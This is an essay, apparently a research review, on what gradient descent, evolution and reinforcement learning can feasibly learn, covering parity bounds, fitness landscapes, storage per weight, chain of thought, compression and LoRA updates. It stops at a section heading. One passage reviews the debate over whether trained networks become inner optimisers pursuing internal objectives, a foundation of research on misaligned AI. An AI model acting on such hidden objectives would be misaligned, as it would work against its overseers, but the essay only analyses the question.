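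The bound holds for every network architecture, but it assumes that the errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, whereas errors in real gradients come mostly from random sampling. The theorem also rules out only methods that work for every subset of the bits, so a learner with one parity built in can still find that parity immediately.

### Evolution as a form of learning

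*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) asks which mechanisms natural selection can produce with realistic populations in a realistic number of generations. In its model, an organism meets conditions described by n variables, such as whether each of n proteins is present. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination of these variables. The organism's genome encodes a function r, which determines its actual responses. The organism gains a point whenever r and f agree and loses one whenever they disagree, so its performance is the average of f × r, which lies between −1 and 1.

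In each generation, the current genome produces a limited number of mutants, and the performance of each is estimated from a limited number of experiences. If some mutants beat the current genome by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next genome is chosen from those that perform about as well as the current one, which may include the current genome itself. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if, for every ideal function in the class and every starting genome, this process almost certainly gets within any specified distance of perfect performance. The population, the number of generations and the amount of computation may grow only polynomially with n and the required accuracy, for example as n² or n³ but not as 2ⁿ.

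Valiant proved that conjunctions without negations, such as "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present", are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. If an organism should respond only when this conjunction is true, one that always responds is wrong on 7/8 of the combinations. Making the response depend on x₁ reduces this to 3/8. Even an irrelevant condition helps at first, because an organism that responds only when x₄ is present is wrong on half the combinations. Selection can therefore add irrelevant conditions, but it removes them once all three relevant ones are in place, because dropping an irrelevant condition then improves performance.

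Parities are not evolvable in this sense, because no mutant does better than chance until it has exactly the right subset of inputs. Valiant concedes that arbitrary parities look unnatural as biological functions. He argues that the theory predicts this, since evolution could not have relied on a general ability to produce them.

The division between polynomial and exponential growth is a crude test of feasibility. Valiant's proof for conjunctions uses on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences to test each mutant, where n is the number of conditions and ε is the permitted error. With 50 conditions and an error of 0.1, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ experiences, which counts as feasible because the bound is polynomial. A sharper proof might need far fewer. The negative result for parity does not have this weakness, because the resources required quickly become impossibly large.

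Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* builds on his 2008 proof that evolvability in Valiant's model is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to learning from correlational queries. A learner can simulate each generation with such queries because a mutant's performance is its correlation with the ideal function. Conversely, a mutation algorithm can answer a learner's queries through survival. Roughly, a mutant can match the queried function in a small part of its behaviour, so that it survives if that function correlates with the ideal one, and the surviving genome records the answer for later generations.

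The equivalence implies that, for any given distribution of conditions, every class learnable from statistical queries is also evolvable, which Valiant had shown only for simple cases. It also puts natural selection under the same limit as gradient descent on squared error with noisy averages, because that procedure also gets information about the labels only through correlations.

Feldman found that the same classes remain evolvable if the tolerance is fixed or if selection keeps only the best mutants. Changing the measure of fitness has a larger effect. If organisms can give graded responses and fitness depends on squared error, evolution gains the full power of statistical queries. This is more power than it has without those changes when the mechanism must work for every distribution of conditions. Parity remains out of reach because the bound in the previous section applies to all statistical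 queries.

### Uphill paths that are too long

Evolution fails on parity because no small change is an improvement. It can also fail to finish adapting in a reasonable time when improvements are always available. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, studied this using fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to every version of a genome. Two versions are neighbours if they differ by one mutation, and a local peak is a version with no fitter neighbour. Biologists had traditionally assumed that selection reaches some local peak quickly if nothing else interferes.

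A genome of three bits has eight versions, which can be ordered 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, so that each differs from the next by one bit. If fitness rises from 0 to 7 in that order, the only peak is 100, a single mutation away from 000. But a population that starts at 000 and always happens to take the smallest improvement visits all eight versions. With 50 bits, the same arrangement has routes to the peak of one step and of about 10¹⁵ steps.

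On other landscapes, every route is long. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, uses paths on which each version of a genome has no neighbours on the path except the versions just before and after it. Such a path can include at least 9/64 of all versions of the genome. If fitness rises along the path and is lower everywhere else, a population that starts at the bottom must follow the whole path. For a genome of 50 bits, this takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ successful mutations, or 18 billion years at one per hour.

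A landscape like that needs intricate interactions among all 50 positions, but simpler landscapes can also be hard to climb. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs one whose genome is a chain of blocks with eight positions each. Each interaction involves only two or three positions, and one can check all the interactions by moving along the chain while keeping at most four positions in view. From one particular starting version of the genome, every uphill path is exponentially long. Other known algorithms, which do not have to improve fitness at every step, can find the highest peak of such landscapes efficiently, so the obstacle is specific to the search method, as it was with parity and elimination.

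Other theorems put an upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach a peak. If each of n positions contributes to fitness independently, no uphill path has more than n steps. Kaznatcheev's 2026 paper shows that if fixing k positions makes all the others independent, always taking the largest improvement reaches a peak within 2²ᵏ(n − k + 1) steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, that is about 64,000 steps.

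Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that long paths can occur even on landscapes with a single peak, where no two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly on the hardest rugged landscapes. Kaznatcheev calls it "an open empirical question" how many natural landscapes are hard.

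This constraint limits how fast a population approaches a peak but does not keep the resulting mechanisms simple. A population on a hard landscape can always improve further, and Kaznatcheev argues that this permits open-ended evolution even when the number of possible genomes is finite.

### How networks find small parities

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the theoretical limit. They trained networks on parities of k bits out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. Their 15 main configurations ranged from ordinary ReLU networks to single neurons with wave-shaped responses. Every combination of configuration, batch size and loss succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, for at least one of the four step sizes tried. Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k, as the statistical query bound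 would suggest. None of the networks had a built-in preference for functions of a few bits.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. SGD does not seem to have been searching at random for the right subset, because a random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, and Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. They also found that the time to success depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network was trained on.

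A single ReLU unit with 51 inputs, whose weights all start at 1, illustrates what happens instead. For a simple loss that rewards agreement with the label, the slope for the weight on bit xᵢ depends on the average of y × xᵢ over the inputs for which the weighted sum is positive. If xᵢ is one of the k relevant bits, it cancels out of the label, and y × xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 bits; otherwise, it is a parity of k + 1 bits. Because the weights start equal, the sum is positive when most of the inputs are positive. When k is even, this condition correlates slightly with both parities, but more strongly with the smaller one. One can calculate the sizes of the slopes exactly and roughly estimate how many examples it takes to tell them apart.

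| Relevant bits (k) | Slope for a relevant bit | Slope for an irrelevant bit | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 10³ |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | 10¹² |

The first gradient thus identifies the right subset if it is measured precisely enough. With smaller batches, the difference accumulates over many steps. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it kept growing while the loss and accuracy did not improve.

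They could analyse the delay fully in an idealised network that multiplies together k weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs that contains one relevant bit. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 3, this gives the same accelerating growth, dv/dt = v², that makes small leads widen in linear self-attention. They proved that, as the number of inputs grows, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

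The progress may be invisible, but it still takes computation. The largest search in the main experiments involved 27,405 subsets, whereas choosing ten bits out of 50 would involve about 375,000 times as many. On larger problems, Barak and colleagues found that training times grew faster than the initial power law. Widening the networks helped only up to a point, because the steps that amplify the signal have to happen one after another.

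The training procedure strongly affected what was learned in recent experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and ordinary layered networks on parities of half the input bits. In 10,000 steps, the ordinary network reliably learned parities with inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also managed 16 bits with 8,000 examples but did worse with more. When every batch was new, it failed on inputs longer than 10 bits.

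More data cannot make the right subset harder to identify, so the cause must lie in the optimisation. After 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples of 18 bits, the transformer's accuracy on its training data was still only 50.6%. After 100,000 steps, it reached 100% on both training and new data. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 steps could easily have mistaken slow training for a limit on what gradient descent can learn. Paren suggests that varied data weaken the signal relative to the noise in each gradient, but did not test this. The comparison between the architectures is also imprecise, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and the two used different step sizes.

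### Ways around the limit

The statistical query bound depends on averaging, so a learner that can recover single examples escapes it. In a batch of b examples, the fraction with some property is a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with error below 1/(2b) reveals the exact count. When the batch is a single example, the answer reveals whether that example has the property. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that queries this precise can reconstruct whole examples bit by bit, and can therefore imitate any efficient method that learns from examples, including elimination.

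The proof needs a modest number of queries, 10m(n + 1)/δ, to imitate a method that uses m examples of n bits, with a failure allowance of δ. For 60 examples of 50 bits and δ = 0.1, that is 306,000 queries, compared with the 103 million that a learner might need for ten-bit parity at a tolerance of 0.1. Gradient descent with small batches and sufficiently precise arithmetic can in principle imitate such methods too, so there is no theorem that all forms of gradient descent fail on parity. But these results rely on networks constructed so that their training steps carry out another algorithm, so they do not explain what a network with random starting weights will learn.

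The bound also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability 3/4, so that its average is 1/2. The label x₁x₂x₃ then has an average product of 1/4 with x₁ and only 1/16 with the irrelevant bit x₄. Partly correct solutions now get some credit, and each relevant bit can be identified on its own. Paren cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that gradient descent can learn parities under suitable non-uniform distributions. The difficulty of learning parity on uniform bits is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of learning a similar function on natural data, where inputs are rarely independent coin flips.

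### Intermediate rewards

Extra terms in the function itself can also help gradient descent learn it. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ instead of x₁x₂x₃ alone. This label has a correlation of 1 with x₁ and 0 with every other single bit, so gradient descent finds x₁ easily. The network then needs only one more bit to get x₁x₂, which also correlates with the label, and one more after that to get x₁x₂x₃. When the label is x₁x₂x₃ alone, neither x₁ nor x₁x₂ correlates with it.

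Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity they call the leap. To calculate it for a function of bits, put the function's terms in the best possible order and count the new variables that each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts. It is 1 for the three-term function and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. They conjecture that SGD needs a training time of about

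d^max(leap, 2)

where d is the number of inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors. With 50 inputs, this is 2,500 for the three-term function and 125,000 for x₁x₂x₃. For ten bits the contrast is extreme. A function with ten terms, each adding one bit to the last, still has a leap of 1, while the single ten-bit product has a leap of 10 and a predicted time of about 10¹⁷.

The function with more terms is far easier to learn, even though it takes more symbols to write down and contains the hard product as one of its parts. Description length is therefore a poor predictor of training time. The formula is still a conjecture in general, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, with two-layer networks and technical restrictions on SGD. The exponent in that version agrees with the known lower bounds for correlational queries.

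Labels for intermediate results have a similar effect. Suppose that every example for the ten-bit parity comes with the running parity after the first relevant bit, after the second, and so on. The first of these labels equals one of 50 bits, and simple correlations reveal which. The second equals the first label times one of the remaining 49 bits. In total, the learner has to consider 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 candidates instead of 10.3 billion. Text in which people write out their working can supply labels of this kind to a language model. (Writing out the steps also allows a transformer to perform more operations in series, which is a separate advantage.)

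Biological evolution has no teacher to label intermediate steps, but an environment can reward them. Valiant's negative result applies to one phase of evolution with one ideal function. If the ideal function changes, what evolved in one phase can serve as input to the next. A population might first evolve simple conjunctions because each is useful, then combine their outputs into a second layer, and so on. Valiant points out that circuits of arbitrary complexity can evolve this way, provided each layer is beneficial on its own. Digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, have evolved a complex logical function through such stages.

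The same tree of 19 exclusive-ors, which computes 20-bit parity, is much easier to find if the environment rewards each exclusive-or separately than if it rewards only the final answer. If only the final answer counts, the partial results are worthless. With separate rewards, the first stage requires finding one pair of inputs among 190, and the later stages are no harder.

Rewards can also lead training away from the complex mechanism. Paren trained networks on data with five simple features, each agreeing with the label 60% of the time, and one longer parity that always agreed. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but in most settings neither learned to use the parity once it involved 10 or more bits. Some functions, such as parities, have no useful intermediate stages, and cryptographers have based several schemes on the difficulty of learning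 parities from noisy labels.

These theorems therefore limit how large a step a learner can take without intermediate reward, but not how many rewarded steps it can take. They also have consequences for the form of the result. Valiant argues that if each stage can add only a function from a fairly limited class, evolved systems should consist of many small modules with identifiable roles, however large the whole becomes.

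## How much a network can hold and how much training can teach it

Staged rewards can lead gradient descent to very large mechanisms, but a mechanism has to fit into a fixed number of weights and run in a fixed number of layers. Any information in the mechanism that doesn't come from the architecture or the starting weights also has to come from training.

### Storage per weight

Trained networks store far less than the raw capacity of their weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much they store by training language models on biographies of invented people, written in English from templates. Each person had a name, pronoun, birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), field of study (100) and employer (263), all picked at random so the information was easy to count. Each person's details take about 48 bits, and the name adds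 roughly ten more. A model's remaining uncertainty about these facts after training gives the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, ten million weights can hold facts about roughly 350,000 people. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each after training lost nothing, so the models trained with 1,000 repetitions used a quarter of the available space. Rounding to 4 bits reduced their storage to 0.7 bits per weight.

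How many useful facts a network stores also depends on the rest of its training text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When a special marker was put in front of the useful text, storage fell by only a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on meaningless text instead. Each training sequence was 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to write out the data with the trained model's predictions than without them, and repeated this with more and more sequences until the difference stopped growing. For 16-bit weights, the maximum difference averaged 3.51 bits per weight, with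 individual models between 2.9 and 3.9, and they summarise the capacity as about 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83.

Several differences could explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting exact sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that the models met in varied sentences and could later use to answer questions. The amount of repetition also differed. One model with 6.86 million weights had room for about 36,000 random sequences, and its training run was long enough to show it that many sequences almost 60,000 times each. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters most. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test with random labels. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may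 miss the best weights, so measurements like theirs are lower bounds on what a network could hold.

An arbitrary table for 20-bit inputs needs about 290,000 to 520,000 weights at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, compared with the theoretical minimum of 65,536. That is still tiny for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

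### Steps in series

A network can compute for longer without storing more information. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares models that run their layers once with models that run the same layers four times, at sizes from 1 million to 40 million weights. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per weight.

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token it produces, so the number of serial steps per token doesn't depend on the input's length. Theorists relate such networks to TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Parity belongs to TC⁰ because two layers of threshold units are enough to count the ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that TC⁰ circuits can closely approximate any transformer of fixed depth, and that TC⁰ probably doesn't include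 the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

Suppose a transformer is given a list of 1,000 towns and the roads between them, and must determine whether one town can be reached from another. Following one road at a time may take 999 steps. It is faster to work out which towns lie within two roads of each other, then within four, then within eight, which covers every route in ten rounds. A million towns would take 20 rounds, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for this problem. Widening a transformer of fixed depth instead would probably require an infeasible number of extra units.

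These claims are about what happens as the number of towns grows, and they rest on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved. For any fixed maximum number of towns, a deep enough transformer can solve the problem in one pass.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, loosens the limit. When a model writes an intermediate result as a token, that token goes back into the first layer, so the next pass can build on the final layer's output. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 50,000 layers in series, although each token carries only about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 130,000 entries.

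*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a strong version of this for transformers that calculate with a constant number of bits per number. Without written steps, they can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, and such circuits cannot feasibly compute parity on long inputs. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks such as combining permutations and repeated squaring, especially in shallow models.

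According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer gains little power from writing out intermediate steps if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can simulate any computer program when the number of steps is unlimited.

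These theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, but training might not find those weights. Written reasoning also doesn't always reduce the amount a network needs to store. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that, for some sets of N items, the number of weights needed to memorise them grows roughly in proportion to N with or without written reasoning.

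### Short programs and fast programs

A limit on running time can conflict with a preference for short descriptions. Suppose an agent has to make 20 left-or-right choices in a row. A program that tries every route to find the best one takes only a few lines, but it evaluates 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 routes. A program built from rules of thumb might take thousands of lines but choose a good route in 20 steps. Which program is simpler depends on whether simplicity is measured by description length or running time.

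This distinction is central to a dispute about what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued that a trained network may itself be an optimiser that searches for actions that meet some internal objective. Some tasks require a complicated policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a search procedure is a compact way to specify one. Training tends to favour simpler algorithms, so it should tend to favour search. The researcher John Wentworth made the stronger claim that we can probably rule out a collection of situation-specific computations, because it would be much less compact than a search with a simple objective.

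The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, from August 2022, replies that this argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. By that measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a list may be to shuffle it at random until it is in order. But gradient descent adjusts a network whose computation per pass is fixed, at perhaps 50 serial steps of 100 million multiplications each. If the network uses some of that computation to evaluate bad candidates, it has less left for producing a good answer directly. The post concludes that search is much less likely to emerge than many people believe. It allows exceptions for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, and does not rule out other kinds of goal-directed behaviour, such as the feedback control in a thermostat.

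Wentworth answered that good search methods evaluate few candidates. People mostly solve hard problems by splitting them into parts and using analogies, and he counted this as search because it works for a wide range of problems. The post's author used "search" only for processes that compare many candidates, so they disagreed partly about what the word means.

Another commenter defended the preference for short descriptions on different grounds, arguing that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. The author replied that the pressure towards short descriptions would be negligible in a network consisting of a single square matrix, because almost all random matrices have no description shorter than the matrix itself.

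The reply to Hubinger and colleagues is convincing against brute-force search within a single pass. It is weaker against an efficient general method, and it does not apply in the same way to a model that can write thousands of tokens and try several candidates in the text. Neither side reports measurements of which kind of program training produces.

### How much complexity the data can justify

Information theory offers a way to weigh a mechanism's complexity against its usefulness. Suppose someone wants to send a text of n tokens in as few bits as possible. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the sender can encode that token in log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. But the receiver also needs the model. A two-part code counts both:

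total bits = bits to describe the model + n × average bits per token

Adding a mechanism that takes K bits to describe and saves s bits per token changes the total by K − ns. The mechanism therefore pays for itself if

s > K/n

For example, saving 0.001 bits per token over 10¹³ tokens offsets the size of a mechanism of up to 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. Storing that many bits would take 5 billion weights at 2 bits each. Even a mechanism that is useful for only one token in a million can be large. If it saves 10 bits whenever it applies, it saves 0.00001 bits per token on average, enough to offset 12.5 megabytes over the same text. Over a billion tokens, it would offset only 10,000 bits.

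Even an ideal compressor, which always chooses the shortest total code, therefore has no fixed limit on complexity. If a mechanism saves a given number of bits per token, the longest description of it worth including grows in proportion to the amount of data. Repeated passes through the same text do not raise this limit, because the compressed message encodes the text only once.

Gradient descent falls short of an ideal compressor, which would minimise the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded with it. The training loss measures only the length of the encoded data, and weight decay is at best a rough substitute for measuring the length of the model's description. Training can therefore miss a mechanism that would save more bits on the data than it takes to describe, or leave useless content from the starting weights in place. It can also memorise random labels. An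 ideal compressor would gain nothing by this, because storing a random bit in the model takes at least as much space as it saves.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks still change mechanisms at about the point where a two-part code would. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The images also contained other clues to the answer, a colour that tended to go with it and a watermark drawn from a set of random patterns. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark could be highly predictive, but networks had to memorise many patterns to use it.

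The theory predicts when a network should switch from one clue to another. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a rule based on the digit's shape takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. With 10,000 examples, each rule requires 6,000 bits in total, counting both the description and the remaining uncertainty. An ideal compressor would use colour with fewer examples and shape with more.

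Marty and colleagues used a method called prequential coding to estimate the description length of each clue. For each clue, they trained networks on data in which only that clue was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples before the network reached its final performance, so a clue that took more examples to learn counted as more complex. They then trained other networks on images with competing clues and shuffled one clue at a time to see which one the networks relied on.

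The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks gave up colour earlier when it was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch to the watermark when it had more patterns. They switched gradually, though, because a network can use two clues at once, which the theory did not allow. With enough data, networks also abandoned the digit's shape for the watermark, a clue that would fail on images with new watermarks. This is strong evidence for a trade-off between complexity and data in this task. However, the measure of complexity depends on how quickly networks learn each clue, so the test does not show that networks prefer short descriptions in any sense independent of learning speed.

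### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, has a similar formula. A Bayesian learner considers all possible weights and gives more probability to those that predict the data well. With n examples, the learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss in that region and λ is its learning coefficient. (The formula leaves out smaller terms.) The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the requirement on the loss becomes stricter. If we accept only weights whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum, their volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

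For example, the two-weight network that multiplies by 3 has a squared error below ε in a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 3. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights separately, the acceptable region would be a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. In general, λ is half the number of weights when the data fix each one, and it is smaller when many settings compute the same function.

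The logarithm appears because n examples can distinguish average losses that differ by about 1/n. The acceptable volume is then roughly (1/n)^λ, and the information needed to pick it out is λ log n. For 10¹³ tokens, log₂ n is about 43, so each unit of λ adds 43 bits. Reducing the loss by 0.001 bits per token would offset an increase in λ of about 230 million, equivalent to 460 million weights that each need a separate value.

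This is again a preference for simplicity that more data can outweigh. The formula describes a Bayesian learner with a large amount of data, but SGD follows a single path through the weights and may not reach the region the formula predicts. Researchers have still used estimates of λ to track how networks change during training.

### When the learner needs a longer program than the source

Simple data sources can also require complicated models. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add a time limit to the two-part code. Among the programs that can predict the data within a given amount of computation, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are what still looks random to a learner with that much computation. Random tokens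 have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than guessing. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has almost none, although a short program produced it, because no feasible computation can find the pattern.

Finzi and colleagues illustrated the idea with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and acquired a lot of structure. The three rules have equally short descriptions, but the trained models had very different amounts of structure.

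A learner with enough time could predict rule 54 with a very short program that applies the rule 48 times. A learner with fewer steps has to use shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that move along the row and knowing what happens when they collide. A further experiment compared models that predicted the final state directly with models that worked through intermediate states. Direct prediction did better at low computing budgets, and its estimated epiplexity rose at first as the budget increased. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step approach suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the simple rule. In this case, the fast program was more complicated, as the critics of inner search would expect.

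A learner may also need abilities that the source of the data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a random table that gave the probability of each symbol following another. The program only looked up these probabilities, but the model saw the table with some entries missing. To predict well, it had to look up the entries it was given and estimate the others from the sequence so far. Models learned to do both, and their estimated epiplexity was higher than when the whole table was either visible or hidden.

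Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the learner's best program can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved this. They did prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Logarithmic growth is very slow, so the main evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments. The experimental estimates depend on how well the researchers trained their networks, since a better training method might find a shorter code.

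For natural data, epiplexity (the amount of learnable structure) can be estimated from scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited computation, the estimate is proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens and β measures how quickly the loss falls with more data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much learnable structure. A fixed reduction in loss per token would make ten times as much structure worth learning, but the possible reductions get smaller once the model has learned the easiest patterns.

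### Compression and performance on new data

A short description also limits how far training performance can mislead. At most 2^C different models can have a description of exactly C bits, so it is unlikely that any of them does much better on m random examples than it does in general. For errors between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

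With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has an error rate at most about 6 percentage points higher on new data than on its training data. If we instead count all the bits in 8 billion 16-bit weights, the bound on this gap is 211, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and they look for ways to compress the model to get a tighter one.

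For a language model that compresses to 10¹⁰ bits after training on 10¹³ tokens, the formula bounds the gap between loss on training data and loss on new data at about 1.9% of the loss's range. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not, so a real guarantee for text needs a more careful proof. The bound can still be useful for a very complex model because the theorem doesn't limit C itself, and C can grow in proportion to the data without weakening the guarantee.

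*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to models already pretrained on large amounts of text. It holds the pretrained weights fixed and describes only the change that further training makes. If that change is very small, the bound is useful even when the whole model is enormous.

### Information in rewards

Pretraining provides information with every token. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, that token provides 3 bits, and 10,000 such tokens provide 30,000. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for each. When a program checks only whether the final answer is right, the reward for an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts succeed. A million right-or-wrong rewards therefore provide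 at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, regardless of how much computation went into the attempts.

This restricts what training can learn about facts that only the reward reveals, but it doesn't limit the complexity of mechanisms that the learner could in principle work out for itself. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules take very few bits to describe, but its trained networks contain megabytes of weights and play at a superhuman level. With unlimited time, a short program could find perfect moves from the rules alone. AlphaZero has to choose moves quickly, so a long program can be useful even though the task supplies little outside information. (AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own search at each move, which gave it a more detailed signal than the final result of each game.)

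### How small an update can be

In language models, small changes to the weights are often enough for reinforcement learning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to restrict the change, freezes a weight matrix and adds a low-rank matrix to it, trained as the product of two narrow matrices. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at very low ranks. It also describes an experiment in which LoRA substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

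*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a test on difficult mathematics problems with Qwen 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Accuracy was roughly stable from rank 1 to rank 32 and lower at rank 64, and training collapsed at ranks 128 and 256. At rank 8, the update had 22 million trainable numbers and accuracy was 78.1%. The collapses seem to come from a problem in the optimisation, and they do not show that a good update has to be simple. One failed run had an effective rank (a measure of how many directions the update uses) of 9.7, lower than the 13.8 of the working update at nominal rank 64. The test used only one random seed.

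Even these small updates can hold more information than the rewards supply. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound on capacity of about 2 bits per trainable number in a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, a rank-one update to Qwen 3 8B could hold over 5 million bits, while 100,000 pass-or-fail rewards supply at most 100,000 bits.

TinyLoRA, a method used for the generalisation bounds above, can reduce the update to a single trainable number. It multiplies that number by a fixed random matrix and applies the result along the main directions of the pretrained weights. A 32-bit number can select among at most 2³² updates, so it contributes at most 32 bits of information. If such an update improves a model's performance, nearly all of the mechanism responsible must already be in the pretrained weights.

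This supports the idea that reward mostly selects among existing mechanisms in language models. The two-part code offers an explanation, because after pretraining it only has to describe the parts of a mechanism that are still missing. Marty and colleagues similarly explain why pretraining makes complex solutions available with less data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also cites studies in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

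But none of this proves that reward can only select among mechanisms the network already has. Small updates may be enough for some improvements, while longer training with larger updates may build something new. AlphaZero shows that self-play training can build complex mechanisms from random starting weights. To settle the question for language models, researchers would have to identify the circuits responsible for an improvement and check whether they existed before reinforcement learning.

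Selection can also lead to new abilities. Suppose a pretrained model can already check a calculation and try a different method, but rarely does either. A small update that makes it do both more often could let it solve problems through long written reasoning, even if no new mechanism appears in any single forward pass.

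## Experiments on the complexity of the functions networks learn

Researchers can study a network's function without looking inside it, by changing its inputs and recording how its outputs change. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly used small classifiers. Researchers have since disputed why networks tend to learn simple functions and when this tendency helps.

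### The order of learning

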